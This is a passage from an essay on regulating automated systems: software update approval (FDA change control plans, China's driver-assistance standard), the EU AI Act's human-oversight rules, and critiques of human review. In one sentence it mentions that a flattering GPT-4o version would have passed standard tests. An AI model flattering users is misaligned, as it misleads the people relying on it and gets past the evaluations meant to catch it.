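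In July 2026 China's industry ministry announced a mandatory national standard for driver assistance that applies from 1 January 2027. The standard sets requirements for the system's functions, data recording and user training, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). It gives officials a fixed benchmark for testing updated cars, which a filing alone does not.

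How much the filing rule delays an urgent patch depends on what officials do with the filing. If the maker only has to submit a form, it loses perhaps a day. If officials must review each filing before the maker can release the patch, the rule is in effect an approval requirement, and cars keep the fault during the review.

### Approving medical software changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a significant change to a medical device before the maker can release it. This process works better for a pacemaker than for software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their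 risks. The maker can then release those changes without seeking approval again, as long as it follows the plan.

The FDA worked through a hypothetical case in a 2019 discussion paper, when the idea was still a proposal. A program in an intensive care unit reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient is becoming unstable. The maker plans to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies. It collects data from hospitals, retrains the program and tests it by the agreed method. If the new version passes, the maker releases it and records the change.

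Suppose the approved version catches 95 of every 100 emergencies and gives 50 false alarms a day (these numbers are invented). A retrained version passes if it catches 95 and gives 30 false alarms, but fails if it catches 93 and gives 10, even though some nurses might prefer it and respond faster to each alarm. The maker can't decide after seeing the results that fewer false alarms justify missing two more emergencies in every 100.

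In the FDA's example, the maker later finds that the program can also predict instability 15 minutes before it begins. The plan did not cover prediction, so the maker has to return to the agency before claiming this ability. A doctor might treat a patient differently because of a forecast, and nobody has reviewed whether that would be safe.

This approach moves the slow part of the review to a time when no patient is waiting for a fix. But it covers only changes that somebody foresaw, and the plan's tests detect only the problems they measure. For example, an approved plan built on OpenAI's standard tests would have let through the flattering version of GPT-4o.

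The EU's AI Act contains a similar idea. A provider, the company that develops an AI system, must have a high-risk system assessed again after a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start don't count as substantial modifications. However, in the original text shown in the European Commission's *Article 43*, most kinds of high-risk system need only an internal assessment by the provider, so many European plans would not get the independent review that an FDA plan gets.

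### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The AI Act also regulates the people who watch the machine. European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly;
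- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Two competent people must separately confirm a match from a biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration and border work where they consider it disproportionate, although a false match probably does the most harm in these areas.

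The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together the two articles come close to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. They cover power and knowledge well but are weaker on fitness and motivation, and neither sets a minimum time for a decision. An employer who gives a trained and authorised reviewer 15 seconds per case could argue that it complies, though a court might decide that this is not "effective" oversight.

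The wording on automation bias is also weak, because making people aware of the bias does little to prevent it. Urging people to pay attention did not help in the vigilance experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act places too much of the duty on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Even if the provider puts a warning in the manual, the employer still decides how many cases a reviewer handles in a morning.

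None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start date for most high-risk systems, originally 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

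Even then it will not directly cover most of the machines described so far. Cars and drones are on a separate list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to products on that list, not including Article 14. The 2026 amendments moved machinery to the same list, though the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, so it would not cover a European Patriot battery.

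The amendments exempt high-risk systems already on the market before the start date until their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Providers of older systems therefore have a reason to avoid any repair large enough to count as a significant change, even if the system needs a redesign.

### Does requiring a human overseer help?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests people do badly. People defer to wrong recommendations, and when they overrule an algorithm, they are often wrong to do so.

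If that is right, an oversight requirement makes things worse in two ways. It lets an agency adopt an otherwise unacceptable algorithm on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes. And when a mistake gets through, the blame falls on the clerk or officer who approved it rather than on the people who bought or built the system. The Patriot case fits the second point, since an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order before the F/A-18 shooting.

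Green wants to make institutions responsible instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. If it could not show that its reviewers catch errors, it could not count them as a safeguard. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after approval through a democratic process.

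European regulators accept much of his diagnosis. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns that adding a person does not by itself prevent harmful outcomes and should not be used to "deflect accountability". It cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

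The supervisor instead concludes from this evidence that oversight can work if the overseer has real authority, enough time to react and an interface that supports intervention, and if the system is built to stop when conditions exceed its abilities. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the supervisor wants the organisation to treat the system as if it were deciding alone. That would prevent an employer from escaping the rules by having someone click "approve".

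Sterz and colleagues take a similar position, since they describe the conditions an overseer needs without assuming that overseers usually have them. The cases offer some support. If Boeing had removed the pilots' power to intervene because pilots respond unreliably, the Lion Air crew on the flight before the crash could not have saved their plane.

But Boeing could not have met Green's test, because it had never tested its assumption about pilots under the alarms that a failed sensor triggers. A regulator that demanded this evidence would have found the problem before the plane carried passengers. Green's demand for evidence is therefore compatible with the EDPS's demand for authority and time, and is a good way to check whether overseers have both.

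The EDPS paper describes a British case in which overseeing individual decisions would not have helped. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. A reviewer looking at one student's result could not have seen that the method put students from disadvantaged backgrounds at a particular disadvantage. An outside advisory group might have seen this, but it had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm. Green designed his proposal for cases like this.

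The proposal is harder to apply to a company that updates its software every month, because a public review of each version would take too long. Green was writing about government decisions such as benefits and bail, where an agency can usually wait. It would be more practical to review the oversight arrangement once, and again whenever the machine's behaviour or the overseer's workload changes a lot.

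Another objection is that the evidence may not exist before release. An airline can test pilots in a simulator, but Tesla could only learn how two million drivers would react to a new warning by giving it to some of them. A limited trial with published results would be a reasonable substitute. People do catch errors, but usually no one has measured how many they catch in the particular job. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore goes too far in objecting that there is no evidence that oversight works.

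### Slow approval or untested patches

Whether a regulator should approve updates in advance depends on what the update is for. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fault causes two incidents a week and reviewing the patch takes four weeks. Suppose also that one patch in ten contains a regression that would cause two incidents a week for eight weeks, and that reviewers catch half of these regressions.

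incidents added by waiting = 2 × 4 = 8

incidents prevented by the review = 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 × 8 = 0.8

For this patch, the review does ten times as much harm as good. It would have to take less than three days to do more good than harm. For an update that corrects no known fault, waiting adds no incidents, so the same review is worthwhile if the delay does little other harm. Delaying the release that caused Waymo's school bus regression by four weeks would probably have done the public very little harm, but the same delay to the hotfix would have left the cars passing stopped buses for another month.

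American vehicle law allows all updates without advance approval, so new behaviour goes unreviewed. A strict approval rule would delay corrections along with new behaviour. A regulator could instead require advance review of new behaviour and accept a same-day filing for corrections. Companies would be tempted to describe new features as corrections, and some updates are both, so officials would have to check a sample of the filings afterwards.

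The calculation also holds only if the machines keep running with the fault while people wait for the fix. The long grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing and the airlines a great deal of money, but it kept the old software from killing anyone while Boeing revised it and regulators checked the result.

California's freeway ban on Waymo works the same way. Waymo can patch its software without asking the DMV. If the DMV's review is slow, Waymo loses revenue and passengers lose a faster route, but no driverless Waymo enters a closed freeway lane in California in the meantime.
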